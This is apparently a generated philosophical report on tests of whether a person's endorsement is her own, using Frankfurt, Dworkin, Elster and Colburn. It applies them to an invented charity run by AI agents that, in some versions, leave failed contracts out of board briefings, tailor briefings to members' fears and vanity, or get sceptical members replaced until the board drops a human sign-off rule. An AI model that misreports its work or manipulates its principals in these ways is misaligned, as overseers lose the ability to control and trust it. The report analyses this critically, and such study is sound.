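# Procedural and historical tests of whether an endorsement is one's own

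## What it means to ask whether an endorsement is one's own

Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to decide for herself and to act on motives that are her own. It differs from moral autonomy, Immanuel Kant's idea that a rational being gives itself the moral law. Someone can be personally autonomous whatever the moral content of her aims, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*. The modern discussion began in the 1970s with the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, who asked which decisions deserve protection from people who claim to know better. They answered, roughly, that decisions deserve protection when they express what a person is committed to. John Christman and Alfred Mele later offered rival accounts. Each of the four proposed a test that a preference must pass to count as the person's own, and none of the tests depends on what the preference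 is for.

The same question arises when people approve of an organization that supplies most of what they know about it. A clear example is an AI-run organization, meaning a firm, agency or other body whose daily decisions and reports come mostly from AI systems. The people in charge may approve of its work sincerely and after long thought, but the AI systems may have strongly influenced that thought.

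### Why anyone would test an endorsement

A principal is a person or body on whose behalf an organization acts and who has the authority to direct it. The term comes from the law of agency. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) defines agency as the relationship that arises when a principal assents to another person's acting on her behalf and subject to her control, and that other person agrees. Both parties are persons in the legal definition. This report uses the term more widely, but still requires action on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. An endorsement is a principal's considered approval of what the organization does. Signing an unread page or failing to object is not an endorsement.

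Outsiders usually take a principal's endorsement of an organization as a sign that it has served her well. That inference is sound only if her approval depends on how the organization behaves. If the organization also shapes the principal, her approval may reflect that influence, and she might have approved whatever it did.

Bernard Williams raised this worry about states. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, examines his "critical theory principle", under which people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power does not count if that power produced the acceptance. Officials who teach a state's legitimacy through state-owned media and compulsory schools, and then cite the citizens' belief in it, are arguing in a circle. Aytac contends that the fault is epistemic, a fault in how people came to believe something, and that it can occur where nobody dominates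 anybody. Some citizens, without being coerced, accept a state's account of itself because its power over third parties is part of their own social identity. Aytac counts this against Williams, who wanted the principle to pick out domination. The point helps with AI-run organizations, where AI agents that write reports for a board normally cannot coerce it, but their reports can still lead to the same circular justification.

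In *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, Newey remarks that a disposition to accept a regime may be an "artefact of power". Newey describes Williams's remedy, which is to ask whether the ruled would still have accepted their rulers' legitimacy if they had not been subject to force. The analogous question for a board is whether it would still approve if the AI agents had not written the reports its members read. That is harder to answer, since somebody has to write the reports, and any other author would have influenced the members too.

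So the fact that an endorsement was influenced does not show whether it is one's own. In a passage that Aytac quotes, Williams describes someone who learns that another's power is the *sole* reason she accepts a claim, whereas most approval has several causes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems change what people want, likewise treats preference change as natural and large or rapid shifts that come mainly from the system as the concern.

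There is already some evidence that how much people approve of an AI system can differ from how much it benefits them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, looking for ones that could leave users with distorted beliefs, with value judgments that were not authentically theirs, or with actions at odds with their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in user feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The researchers mostly measured potential for harm, because they could seldom see what users went on to do. A thumbs-up is also a quick reaction, whereas an endorsement is a considered one, so the result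 doesn't show whether users would have changed their ratings on reflection. In a few cases, users apparently did reconsider after sending messages that Claude had drafted, and expressed regret in words such as "it wasn't me".

### An invented example: the relief charity

In an invented case, AI agents run a relief charity. They choose suppliers, negotiate contracts, pay for shipments and report on this work to a board of five people, who have the authority to direct the charity and are its principal. The agents also write the briefings that board members read before each meeting.

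In month 0 the board votes 4 to 1 to keep a rule that a human must sign every contract above $1 million. In month 18 it votes 5 to 0 to drop the rule. Each member says they have thought it over.

Four versions of what happened in between fit these facts.

- (A) The briefings were complete and accurate. Members read about the contracts that went well and the ones that went badly.
- (B) The briefings were accurate as far as they went, but the AI agents left out three contracts that had failed.
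- (C) The AI agents tailored the briefings to each member's fears and vanity. A member who dreaded the blame for late aid read mostly about delays. Another, who liked to think of himself as a pioneer, read that the boldest charities had already given up such rules.
- (D) The briefings were as complete and accurate as in version A. But two members who were sceptical of the AI agents, and had voted to keep the rule, left the board, and candidates whom the AI agents had suggested took their places.

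The vote counts and the members' assurances are the same in all four versions, so an outsider who knew only those could not tell which version had occurred. The subject of the vote also matters, because a signature rule helps the board keep control of the charity, and in month 18 the members vote to give up part of that control.

### Competence and authenticity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as governing oneself, which requires that the considerations and desires directing a person are not simply imposed from outside. Freedom concerns whether a person is unobstructed and has the means to act, while autonomy concerns the desires that move her to act in the first place. In every version of the story, nobody prevents the board members from voting as they please, but it is in doubt whether the preference on which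 they vote is their own.

Philosophers usually divide the conditions of autonomy into two families. Competence conditions cover the abilities a person needs to govern herself, such as rational thought and self-control. Authenticity conditions concern whether the desires and values she acts on are her own. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, apply both to professionals who make decisions with the help of AI systems. They argue that competence suffers when a system gives no sign that it is failing, because the user cannot tell when to rely on it and when to question it. Competence can also decay over time. In one study they cite, auditors who had worked mainly with audit-support systems were less able to carry out audit tasks than others with similar experience. Authenticity is at risk when working with the system biases how a person forms her values, possibly without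 her noticing.

A person's endorsement can fail on competence but not authenticity, or the reverse. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant may lead her to believe, falsely, that the land is degraded scrub, so she applies her own values to the wrong facts. Or she may know what is there, but the assistant has pressed her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs should override protecting it. The four philosophers disagree mostly about authenticity, though Christman, for one, also requires that a person be able to reflect competently.

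How autonomous a person must be for an endorsement to count as her own depends on what is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy separates *basic* autonomy, the minimal status of a responsible and independent adult who can speak for herself, from *ideal* autonomy, which means being maximally authentic and free of manipulation. Most adults have basic autonomy, but perhaps nobody has ideal autonomy. A test that required the ideal would reject nearly every approval a board has given, whether to human managers or to AI agents.

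### One preference, a whole person, a board

Autonomy can describe a person as a whole (global autonomy) or her relation to a single preference, trait or choice (local autonomy). The usual example is an addicted smoker who runs her own life in general but cannot control this one habit. Buijsman and colleagues work at a level in between, the domain of skill, and argue that a professional's autonomy can erode in one domain while staying intact in others. They do not regard every such loss as a harm. A programmer who has lost some of her ability to write code unaided but produces better code with an assistant may have no reason to complain. They consider losing control over one's values much more serious.

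The question about the charity's board is only whether the preference for dropping the signature rule belongs to the members who voted for it. Even if it does, the members may not direct the charity in any larger sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes the philosopher Diana Meyers's distinction between the capacity to decide in particular situations and the capacity to decide the major questions of one's life. Meyers holds that oppressive upbringing can damage the second capacity without damaging the first. Similarly, a board's members could deliberate well on every agenda item and still not decide the charity's major questions, if the AI agents draw up the agenda.

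A board raises a further difficulty because this literature treats autonomy as a property of individual persons, not groups. The tests therefore apply to the five members one at a time, and a verdict on the board's endorsement requires a further step. In versions A, B and C, four members changed their minds. In D only two did, while the member who had opposed the rule from the start still opposed it, and the remaining two votes came from newcomers who may never have favoured it. Someone who examined only individual changes of mind would have less to examine in D, although the board changed its position just as much.

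### Procedural and substantive tests, structural and historical tests

Under a procedural test, whether a preference is the person's own depends on its structure or how it was formed, not on its content. The main attraction of such content-neutral tests is that they protect unpopular choices. If content alone could disqualify some preferences, self-rule would begin to turn into "right-rule", and people who disapproved of a choice could dismiss it as not really the chooser's. Those who favour a substantive test accept some of that risk and also consider what the person prefers, or how independent of others she actually is. Strong versions exclude certain preferences outright, such as a preference for being enslaved, while weak versions exclude no preferences but require something of the person, such as self-respect. A procedural inquiry into the vote of month 18 would cover only how the members'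 preference is structured and how they came to hold it. A substantive inquiry would also cover whether a board that gives up the human signature remains independent enough of the AI agents for its approval to count.

Procedural tests differ over whether a person's past matters. A structural test considers only how her attitudes fit together now. In Frankfurt's, the leading example, a desire is a person's own if she also wants it to be what moves her to act, and identifies with it without reservation. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, uses "internal condition" for everything true of a person's psychology at a moment, apart from how she came to be that way. He quotes Frankfurt's claim that, when someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, it "really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt was writing there about moral responsibility, but his critics raise the same problem for autonomy,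 since a hypnotist could implant the whole arrangement of attitudes the test requires and the victim would then count as autonomous.

Many philosophers respond by adding a condition about the past, which makes the test historical. Dworkin's early account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* summarize it, requires that a person identify with her motive and that others have not decisively influenced that identification in a way that makes it no longer her own choice. Christman's account requires that she would not reject the desire if she reflected on how it arose. Mele asks whether someone produced the attitude in her by bypassing her capacity to assess and control her attitudes. The members' assurances that they have thought it over describe their state of mind in month 18, but versions A to D differ only in what happened in the months before.

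### Certifying and disqualifying

To certify an endorsement is to show that it is the principal's own, and to disqualify it is to show that it is not. A test may be useful for only one of these purposes. If a condition is necessary for an endorsement to be the principal's own, evidence that the condition fails is enough to disqualify the endorsement. Evidence that the condition holds does not certify the endorsement, which may still fail some other requirement. Certifying requires a sufficient condition, which is much harder to defend because a single convincing counterexample, such as the hypnotist, defeats it.

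Aytac reads Williams's principle as negative, meaning that it serves to detect defects in how people came to accept something and does not specify an ideal that their acceptance should meet. Mele makes a parallel distinction about moral responsibility. Under a positive historical requirement, a responsible agent must have a certain kind of past, while under a negative one she must *lack* a certain kind of past, such as one in which manipulators reversed her values overnight without her consent. Mele accepts only the negative requirement because of an imaginary agent, Athena, who springs into existence with a full set of beliefs and values and who, if she is possible at all, might be responsible for the first thing she does. Unlike Athena, the charity's board members all have pasts. But if only a negative requirement is available, a clean record of the eighteen months could establish at most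 that one particular defect is absent.

Telling an adult that her considered approval is not really hers also gives other people a reason to override it, even though respect for autonomy is the usual ground for objecting to paternalism. Courts, which have their own rules for approvals obtained by influence, face this problem every time they set one aside. Disqualifying the board's endorsement would mean only that the members had given no approval anyone could rely on, and that somebody would have to ask them again. It would not show that the members secretly wanted to keep the signature rule, or that the AI agents had run the charity badly.

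## Frankfurt's test of higher-order desire

Frankfurt set out the leading structural test in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), reprinted in Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982). He asks what distinguishes persons from other creatures. Many animals want things, and some even seem to deliberate about how to get them. Frankfurt thinks only human beings also have wants about their wants. A man may want to be less envious, or wish that he cared more about his work.

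### The 1971 account

A *first-order desire* is a desire to do or not to do something. People have many of these at once, including weak ones and ones they are unaware of. Frankfurt uses the word *will* only for an effective desire, meaning a first-order desire that moves a person to act or would move her if she acted. A person's will can therefore differ from what she intends. She may fully intend to stay at her desk but leave because a stronger desire moves her to.

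A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what their craving was like. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he does not want to take it, and he might sensibly make sure he couldn't. His second-order desire has no bearing on what he wants his will to be. By contrast, someone might want her desire to concentrate on her work to determine how she spends the afternoon. She wants that desire to be her will, so she must already have it. Frankfurt calls this kind of second-order desire a *second-order volition*, and he regards having such volitions as essential to being a person.

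A creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions is a *wanton*. Frankfurt counts very young children and all nonhuman animals with desires as wantons, and perhaps some adults. A wanton doesn't care which of his desires prevails, though he need not be impulsive and may reason very well about how to get what he wants.

Frankfurt illustrates the difference with two kinds of drug addict who share the same physiological condition and always give in to their craving. The *unwilling addict* wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win, though it never does. By forming this volition, he identifies with the desire to abstain, taking it as his own, and withdraws from the craving. He can therefore sensibly complain that the force driving him to the drug is not his own, although the craving is in his own head. The *wanton addict* may have the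 same conflict between craving and aversion, but he has no preference about the outcome, so he can neither win nor lose.

Frankfurt's *willing addict* is delighted with his condition and would take steps to revive the craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt holds that the addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him whether he wanted it to or not. Scanlon explains this by pointing out that it is only a coincidence that the addict acts on a desire he wants to act on. Yet Frankfurt thinks the addict takes the drug freely and may be responsible for taking it, because he also wants the craving to move him. In Frankfurt's words, he "has made this will his own".

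The willing addict is the most important case for deciding whether an endorsement is one's own, because it separates owning a desire from being able to have a different one. In *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will*, Stump (1988) lists three conditions for free will in Frankfurt's full sense. A person must have second-order volitions, her will must not clash with them, and she must have that will because of them. Owning the desire that moves her requires only that she want it to move her, even if it would have done so anyway.

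### From free will to autonomy

Frankfurt offered this as an account of free will. Others adopted it as an account of autonomy because the unwilling addict fails to govern himself even though nobody else governs him or stops him from doing anything. Michael Bratman, in *Autonomy and Hierarchy* (2003), starts from the idea that in autonomous action the agent herself directs what she does, and treats Frankfurt's higher-order attitudes as a way to explain what that involves. Dworkin developed a similar view, and *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* (2000) refers to a "Frankfurt-Dworkin" model of personal autonomy.

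One strength of Frankfurt's test is that, like other procedural tests, it sets no limit on what people may identify with. Frankfurt does not restrict their reasons either. He says that a person may form her second-order volitions capriciously and without any thought of morality. Another strength is that the test does not require constant self-examination. Some people act kindly whenever they want to be kind, with no forethought or inner struggle, and by this test their kindness is fully their own.

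Frankfurt's test also fits with the fact that everybody's desires have causes. He contrasts his view with Roderick Chisholm's, on which a free agent herself causes some event in her brain that no other event causes. Frankfurt objects that this theory doesn't rule out a rabbit doing the same, and that nobody has a reason to care about having such a power, since a person who had it would notice no difference. He thinks people care instead about having the will they want, which they could have even if causes beyond their control had determined it. This is a large advantage for a test of endorsement, because if an outside cause were enough to make a preference alien, nobody would have any preferences of her own.

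### What gives a second-order desire its standing?

Watson raised the best-known objection in "Free Agency" (1975). He asked whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order desires too, since a second-order volition is itself just a desire. Suppose an addict craves a drug, wants to abstain, and wants the desire to abstain to win. On Watson's argument, the addict has only added a third competing desire to the first two, and nothing yet shows why the third should settle where *he* stands. A third-order desire in its favour would raise the same question.

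*Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* separates three difficulties that run together here. The *authority* problem is Watson's question of why a higher-order desire should count as the person's own position, and the paper also cites Irving Thalberg, who pressed it in 1978. The *regress* problem, for which it cites Marilyn Friedman and Christman, arises if a desire is autonomous only when a higher one accepts it and the higher one must be autonomous too. The series then either goes on for ever or stops at a desire that nothing has accepted. If it stops, the person's autonomy rests on something that is not autonomous. Christman thinks that any theory on which people "accept" the desires that move them faces this problem. The paper also records the philosopher David Zimmerman's answer that a series that stops in this way may be unavoidable and harmless, since a child has to start from desires that she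 did not choose.

The *manipulation* problem, which the hypnotist's victim illustrates, is that someone else may have produced the higher-order desire. Stump imagines scientists who control a device in a man's brain and use it to make him will to stay in a room. Frankfurt's test handles this case well, because the man has the will the scientists want him to have, not the one he wants. But the scientists could use the device to give him the second-order volition instead, and they would control him just as much. Watson makes the same point with the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who could have effective second-order volitions even though their society has conditioned them to be content.

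Watson identifies a person's standpoint with her values, meaning the ends and principles that she would defend in a cool moment as making for a good life. This answers the authority problem better than Frankfurt's theory does, because a person can reject some of her values only by relying on others. She therefore cannot stand back from all of them at once and ask whether any are hers. But Watson admits that his theory has the same weakness as Frankfurt's, since indoctrination can instil values as well as desires.

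### Four replies

Frankfurt had anticipated the regress in 1971. He granted that only common sense and fatigue stop a person from climbing to ever higher orders. But when she identifies *decisively* with a desire, he argued, her commitment "resounds" through all the orders above it, and no question about a third-order desire remains for her to answer. Watson replied that this ends the series arbitrarily if a decisive commitment is only a refusal to go on. If the commitment instead settles where she stands, it need not be about desires. People usually commit themselves to courses of action. A member of the relief charity's board asks whether to drop the signature rule, and only in an unusual mood would she ask which of her desires about the rule she would like to prevail.

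Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction*, traces Frankfurt's later answers through two essays. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" Frankfurt concedes that being of a higher order does not in itself give a desire authority. He also describes a kind of inner division that the 1971 paper had mentioned only briefly, in which a person's higher-order volitions conflict with one another. A person without such conflict is *wholehearted*. Frankfurt argues that wholehearted commitment is not an arbitrary stopping point by comparing it to arithmetic. Someone who has checked a sum a few times could go on checking for ever, but she can reasonably stop once she believes that any further accurate check would give the same answer. A person who identifies with a desire without reservation stops for the same reason, and Frankfurt adds that by deciding in this way she makes the desire fully her own.

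The comparison removes the charge of arbitrariness, and some critics accept that it also solves the regress problem. According to *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism*, these critics include John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, though they think it does not solve the problems of authority and manipulation. Authority remains a problem because a decision is one more event in a person's mind and, as Bratman pointed out, she can make a decision she does not identify with.

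Frankfurt then gave up the idea that identification is an act. In "The Faintest Passion", a person's endorsement of a desire is her own when she is *satisfied* with it, meaning she has no interest in changing it. Satisfaction is a condition of her whole psychology rather than another attitude within it, so it doesn't need to be endorsed. This ends the regress more cleanly than a decision does. Rostbøll objects that the satisfied person now closely resembles the wanton, who also leaves his desires as they are. Frankfurt tries to distinguish them by requiring that her lack of interest in change come from understanding and evaluating her own state. But Rostbøll doubts that she can evaluate herself without taking a stance, which would restart the regress.

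Rostbøll's dilemma is weaker than it looks, because someone can evaluate her commitments, find nothing she wants to change and stop there, without also having to endorse the evaluation. His other objection is harder to answer. He says that satisfaction simply happens to a person, so an observer also has to know how she came to be satisfied.

In Bratman's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, the motives of people who govern themselves conform to their policies. A self-governing policy is a standing commitment about which desires to treat as reasons when deciding what to do. A trustee might have a policy of giving weight to the speed of deliveries and none to her own fear of criticism. Unlike a passing desire, such a policy ties together what she does over months and years, which gives it a claim to represent her that does not depend on its place in a hierarchy.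 Bratman's *Autonomy and Hierarchy* defends a link between the two that is weaker than the claim that every autonomous act involves a hierarchy. Appealing to policies does little to solve the problem of manipulation, however, because a policy that someone else has planted can organize a person's life as thoroughly as one she worked out alone.

### Why Frankfurt thinks origins do not matter

None of these replies deals with the implanted volition, and Frankfurt did not think they had to. Near the end of the 1971 paper he writes that there is "no incoherence" in supposing that someone else is responsible, even morally responsible, for a person's having free will. In a footnote he supposes that another person deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and says that both may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, although neither is solely responsible. He compares them to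 two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment, each of whom is fully responsible for the light's going on.

Frankfurt's reason has to do with passivity. The unwilling addict is a bystander to the force that moves him. Someone who has the will she wants, and has it because she wants it, cannot claim that it was forced on her, whatever its earlier causes. Rostbøll reports that in "Three Concepts of Free Action" (1975), Frankfurt held that nobody can be a passive bystander to her own second-order volitions. Anyone who forms such a volition is already taking a side, even if a manipulator causes her to take it. The remark that Mele quotes, that it does not matter how a wholehearted person got that way, applies the same idea to moral responsibility.

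Frankfurt's later work on what people care about gives a further reason not to require that a person's commitments come from sound reasoning. In passages that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he observes that something can be important to a person without her having any reasons for it. He suspects that he would go on loving his children even if he somehow concluded that it was undesirable to seek their well-being, and he would not regard that love as alien. If so, a test that required sound reasoning would exclude some of the commitments that are most clearly a person's own.

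These arguments are strong on responsibility but weaker on endorsement. In the footnote, the other person produced only the addiction, and the addict's delight in it could still be his own. The objection is strongest when the manipulator has produced the delight too. A person can also be responsible for an approval that others cannot rely on. A board member whom the AI agents had manipulated might still deserve blame for a careless vote, but her vote would be poor evidence that the agents had served her well. Greenspan takes Frankfurt's later essays to make wholehearted identification part of taking responsibility for one's actions, but thinks it fits better as a requirement of free will.

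### The board in versions A and C

In the charity's story, the test can disqualify some of the votes in version C, where the AI agents tailored the briefings to each member. Suppose the member who dreaded blame for late aid voted out of that fear, but wants to vote only out of concern for the people waiting for aid. She is then in the unwilling addict's position, moved by a desire she rejects. Frankfurt allows that people can be mistaken about their own desires, so she may not know this, and her assurance that she has thought it over doesn't settle the matter.

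But eighteen months of briefings might also have changed what she wants to act on. She may have come to think that a good trustee should feel a dread of late aid and act on it. If she has no doubts about this, her first-order desire, second-order volition and satisfaction all agree. If she had reached the same state in version A by reading complete and accurate briefings, a structural test would have to give the same verdict on both votes. Mele makes the general point with two identical minds that have different histories. Asking whether she could have willed otherwise does not help, because the briefings changed what she wanted without reducing her power to act on it. In both versions she would have voted to keep the rule if she had wanted the opposite desire to prevail.

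The test may even favour version C. Full briefings give a conscientious member worries, and she may vote to drop the rule while part of her still wants to keep it. A briefing designed around her fears can remove that unease. If an endorsement is one's own when it is wholehearted, then the better the AI agents settle the members' doubts, the more genuine the members' approval will appear.

Frankfurt's arithmetic comparison suggests a possible repair. The person who stops checking believes that no further accurate inquiry would change her mind. In version C that belief may be false, because seeing the complete record might change her mind at once. Requiring the belief to be true would separate many cases of C from A. But whether the endorsement was her own would then depend on what was in the charity's files, and not only on how her attitudes fit together.

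Rostbøll prefers to add conditions on the person, borrowed from the philosopher Richard Double, such as self-knowledge, a willingness to examine one's beliefs and desires impartially, and skill in using knowledge. These conditions would disqualify the endorsement of a willing addict who had talked himself into liking a craving he could not resist. They would help less in the board's case, since a perceptive and fair-minded trustee can still draw the wrong conclusion from skilfully chosen facts.

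### Recommender systems

*Recommended Selves* (Brown 2026) applies Frankfurt's idea to recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts, videos or songs a platform's users see. Brown calls the agreement between first-order and second-order desires "volitional alignment" and treats it as one part of authenticity. In Brown's view, recommender systems tend to undermine this agreement because they infer what people want mainly from what they do. Someone who watches a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, may have found it eye-catching but a waste of time, or may have left it playing while her spouse talked to her. A system that records only the twelve seconds cannot distinguish these possibilities and is likely to recommend similar videos.

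Brown supports the diagnosis with an experiment in which the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set limits on their own screen time that they could not easily override. Without payment, 78 percent set binding limits and kept using them through the final weeks of the experiment, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. Many of these people were acting on a first-order desire that they wanted to restrain, as the unwilling addict does. Frankfurt's test suits this kind of influence well because an examiner can discover the conflict by offering people a way to act on their second-order desires, without knowing how the habit began.

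Frankfurt's test works badly for other kinds of influence. Brown describes Farah, an imaginary Muslim woman who has left a conservative family and thinks of herself as progressive. Her social media feed fills with content for conservative Muslims, and she concludes that she must still behave like one. She responds by seeing more of her progressive friends and less of her relatives. In fact, the system chose the content because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Farah has formed a false belief about herself, but, as Brown acknowledges, her second-order desires are not being frustrated. Brown therefore makes self-understanding a separate part of authenticity and argues that recommender systems should explain their recommendations.

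Brown also holds that manipulation produces misalignment because it steers people in ways they cannot endorse. That is true when manipulation changes only what people do, but when it also changes what they endorse, as in version C, there may be no misalignment to detect. Brown's proposal to let users state their preferences through surveys, a choice of feeds or conversation with the system has the same problem. Stated preferences are better evidence of second-order desires than clicks are, but a system that also influenced which preferences people stated could achieve near-perfect alignment partly by changing those preferences.

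Brown does not think such influence is always bad. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realized she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. If she had controlled her feeds closely enough to see only what she already wanted, she might never have found them.

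## Dworkin's requirement of unsubverted reflection

Frankfurt's test gives the same result for a wholehearted approval whether the person reached it alone or somebody else produced it in her. Gerald Dworkin kept Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires but added a condition on how a person comes to endorse what moves her. He was particularly interested in techniques for controlling behaviour. In a paper on these techniques, he listed operant conditioning, psychotropic drugs, electrical stimulation of the brain and psychosurgery, and suggested that they might affect autonomy in different ways and to different degrees.

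### The early formula

In "Autonomy and Behaviour Control" (1976), Dworkin argued that people cannot choose their motives from nothing but can judge them afterwards. *The Concept of Autonomy* (Dworkin 1981) set two conditions for autonomy. The authenticity condition requires a person to identify with the influences that motivate her and assimilate them to herself. The condition of *procedural independence* requires that nothing has influenced this process of identification in ways that make it "in some way alien to the individual" (quoted in Vice 1999, *Personal Autonomy*).

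The second condition, procedural independence, separates a desire that is a person's own from one that is merely part of her history. Vice gives the example of a wife who sincerely dedicates her life to her husband's comfort because she has never learned that she could live any other way. The wife meets the authenticity condition because she identifies with her desire and feels that she lacks nothing. But Vice holds that she lacks procedural independence, since she had no control over the origin of the desire.

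A person can be procedurally independent while being influenced by others in some ways and living as others direct. Dworkin thought that if autonomy excluded living as a priest or a community directs, it would also exclude loyalty, commitment and love. So the relief charity's board members can decide to rely heavily on the AI agents and still meet the condition.

Vice suggests reading the condition as a list of things that must not have happened, such as force, deception or brainwashing, rather than as an account of how to form desires properly. On this reading, failing it need not be permanent. Someone who acquired a belief under compulsion may later examine it and make it her own, if she has kept the ability to do so.

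### Why Dworkin gave up identification

In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin dropped the requirement that a person actually identify with her motives. He redefined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them, or try to change them, in light of higher-order preferences and values. A person who can ask whether to identify with the reasons she now acts on has this capacity, whatever her answer.

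Dworkin revised his early formula partly because the idea of identification drew criticism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Identifying with a desire could mean acknowledging it as part of oneself, but then an addict can identify with his addiction. Or it could mean approving of the desire, but then nobody is autonomous with respect to a fault she admits and regrets. Dworkin also came to think that the formula misdescribed brainwashing, because a brainwasher interferes with the victim's ability to make or reject identifications, not with the identifications themselves. Identification can also change quickly, so that a person identifies with her ambition one week and rejects it the next. Dworkin wanted to describe a quality of whole lives, which he thought one could assess only over long stretches of time.

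Vice answers that identification can be stable without constant review, since someone who examined a motive years ago may still identify with it. She also objects that an unused capacity is worth little. Isabel Archer, the heroine of Henry James's novel *The Portrait of a Lady*, is intelligent, well-meaning and well resourced, but another person's scheming keeps her from directing her own life. Vice argues that Isabel would still count as autonomous by the 1988 definition. The objection is weaker if the capacity must also be free of subversion. Vice points out that Dworkin's short definition does not mention procedural independence, but he discusses the condition elsewhere in the same book.

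The revision suits a theory of autonomous lives, but it is much less useful as a test of a single endorsement. In all four versions of the charity's story, every board member can step back from her motives and reconsider them. The AI agents could fail the 1988 test by destroying or disabling that ability, but none of the briefings does so. An examiner would therefore learn almost nothing from the 1988 test about the vote of month 18. With the early formula, she could ask whether a member stood behind the motive for that vote and how the member came to do so. She would need the second question to distinguish version C from version A, because a skilful manipulator can make sure that the answer to the first is yes.

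### The missing criterion

Procedural independence can show whether an endorsement is a person's own only if an examiner can tell which influences subvert the person's critical faculties and which improve them. Dworkin recognized this and asked for a way to tell them apart that was not ad hoc. He gave hypnotic suggestion, coercive persuasion and subliminal influence as clear cases of subversion. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, notes that Dworkin admitted he could give no general account of the distinction. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, says that a theory of this kind has to spell out what procedural independence requires.

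Others have had the same trouble. Medical ethicists widely agree that manipulation undermines a patient's consent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* reports far less agreement about which influences are manipulative. The disagreement is clearest over nudges, which are subtle, non-coercive influences deliberately introduced to improve people's choices.

The difficulty is clearest in version B, where the AI agents left three failed contracts out of the briefings. The members read carefully, argued with one another and drew a reasonable conclusion from what they had. If subversion means damage to the ability to reflect, their reflection was not subverted, even though the briefings lacked the strongest evidence against their conclusion.

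The examiner cannot object to omission in general. If the charity signed 400 contracts in those eighteen months, no board could have read a report on each, and a good human manager would also have left most of them out. That kind of selection improves a board's reflection. The examiner also cannot easily rely on intention, because the AI agents might have picked contracts for the briefings by size, and the three failures might have been small. If she says that the agents left out facts that mattered, she has to explain what makes a missing fact matter, and Dworkin's condition does not specify this. Vice's example of the wife who did not know of other ways to live suggests that ignorance alone can be enough to fail the condition. If so, nearly everyone fails it, since nobody knows all the alternatives to what she has chosen.

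### Sour grapes

A promising answer comes from work on preferences that may involve no other person. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes, declares them sour and stops wanting them. The fox's new preference is an *adaptive preference*, one that has changed unconsciously to fit the available options. He stops wanting the grapes because he believes he can't have them, not because he has learned anything about how they taste.

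Elster held that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy, but he struggled to say why. He ended up treating autonomy as a "mere residual", whatever is left after removing the desires that irrational mechanisms have shaped. Colburn objects that this is circular, because autonomy defined this way can't explain what makes a mechanism bad.

Elster also needed to distinguish adaptive preferences from *character planning*, which he approved of. Someone who plans her character knows that her options are limited and deliberately trains herself to want what she can have. In both cases limited options change what a person wants. The difference cannot be only that character planning is conscious, since people rarely set out to cultivate their desire for food or sleep, and nobody thinks those desires threaten autonomy. It also cannot be that higher-order preferences direct character planning. Colburn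 uses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband, who strongly prefers not to wash the dishes but also strongly prefers not to have such disobedient preferences. Her wish to be obedient may itself be a case of sour grapes, if her society offers little to women who think for themselves. In that case, the preference that Dworkin's authenticity condition relies on is the adaptive one.

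On Colburn's own account, an autonomous person decides for herself what is valuable and lives accordingly. Deciding for herself requires that she would judge her values worthwhile if she reflected on them, and that her reflection be independent. She loses independence, he argues, when her commitments result from *covert influence*. An influence is covert when it would no longer explain her commitment if she knew of it.

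He borrows an example from Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and at the interval people in the audience want ice cream and suppose this is because it is delicious. Nobody could sincerely hold that preference while thinking that the hidden frames were her only reason for it. Crisp thinks ordinary advertising often works similarly. A customer buys an invented brand of cosmetics called Pongo Peach and explains that she wants to look good, but the advertisements have linked the product with her unconscious desire for adventure. An advertisement that openly advised adventurous people to buy Pongo Peach would be ridiculous and wouldn't sell any.

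In each of these examples, the true explanation does not include the person's own. Ordinarily, anyone explaining why a harpist practises will mention a reason she would give herself, such as that playing well is worthwhile. But an observer explaining why a brainwashed woman joined a cult will disregard her story of seeing the light. The same is true of the fox's story about the grapes, although nobody brainwashed him. If he knew that he called them sour only because they were out of reach, he could no longer believe it for that reason. Character planning differs because the planner knows what she is doing and why.

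This matters for AI-run organizations because a principal's preferences could adapt without anyone trying to change them. Suppose the charity's AI agents negotiate contracts faster than the board can read them. Members may come to feel that human review was never worth much. If they instead admitted to themselves that they could not keep up, and resolved to be content with checking a sample, they would be planning rather than adapting. The board might drop the signature rule by the same vote in either case.

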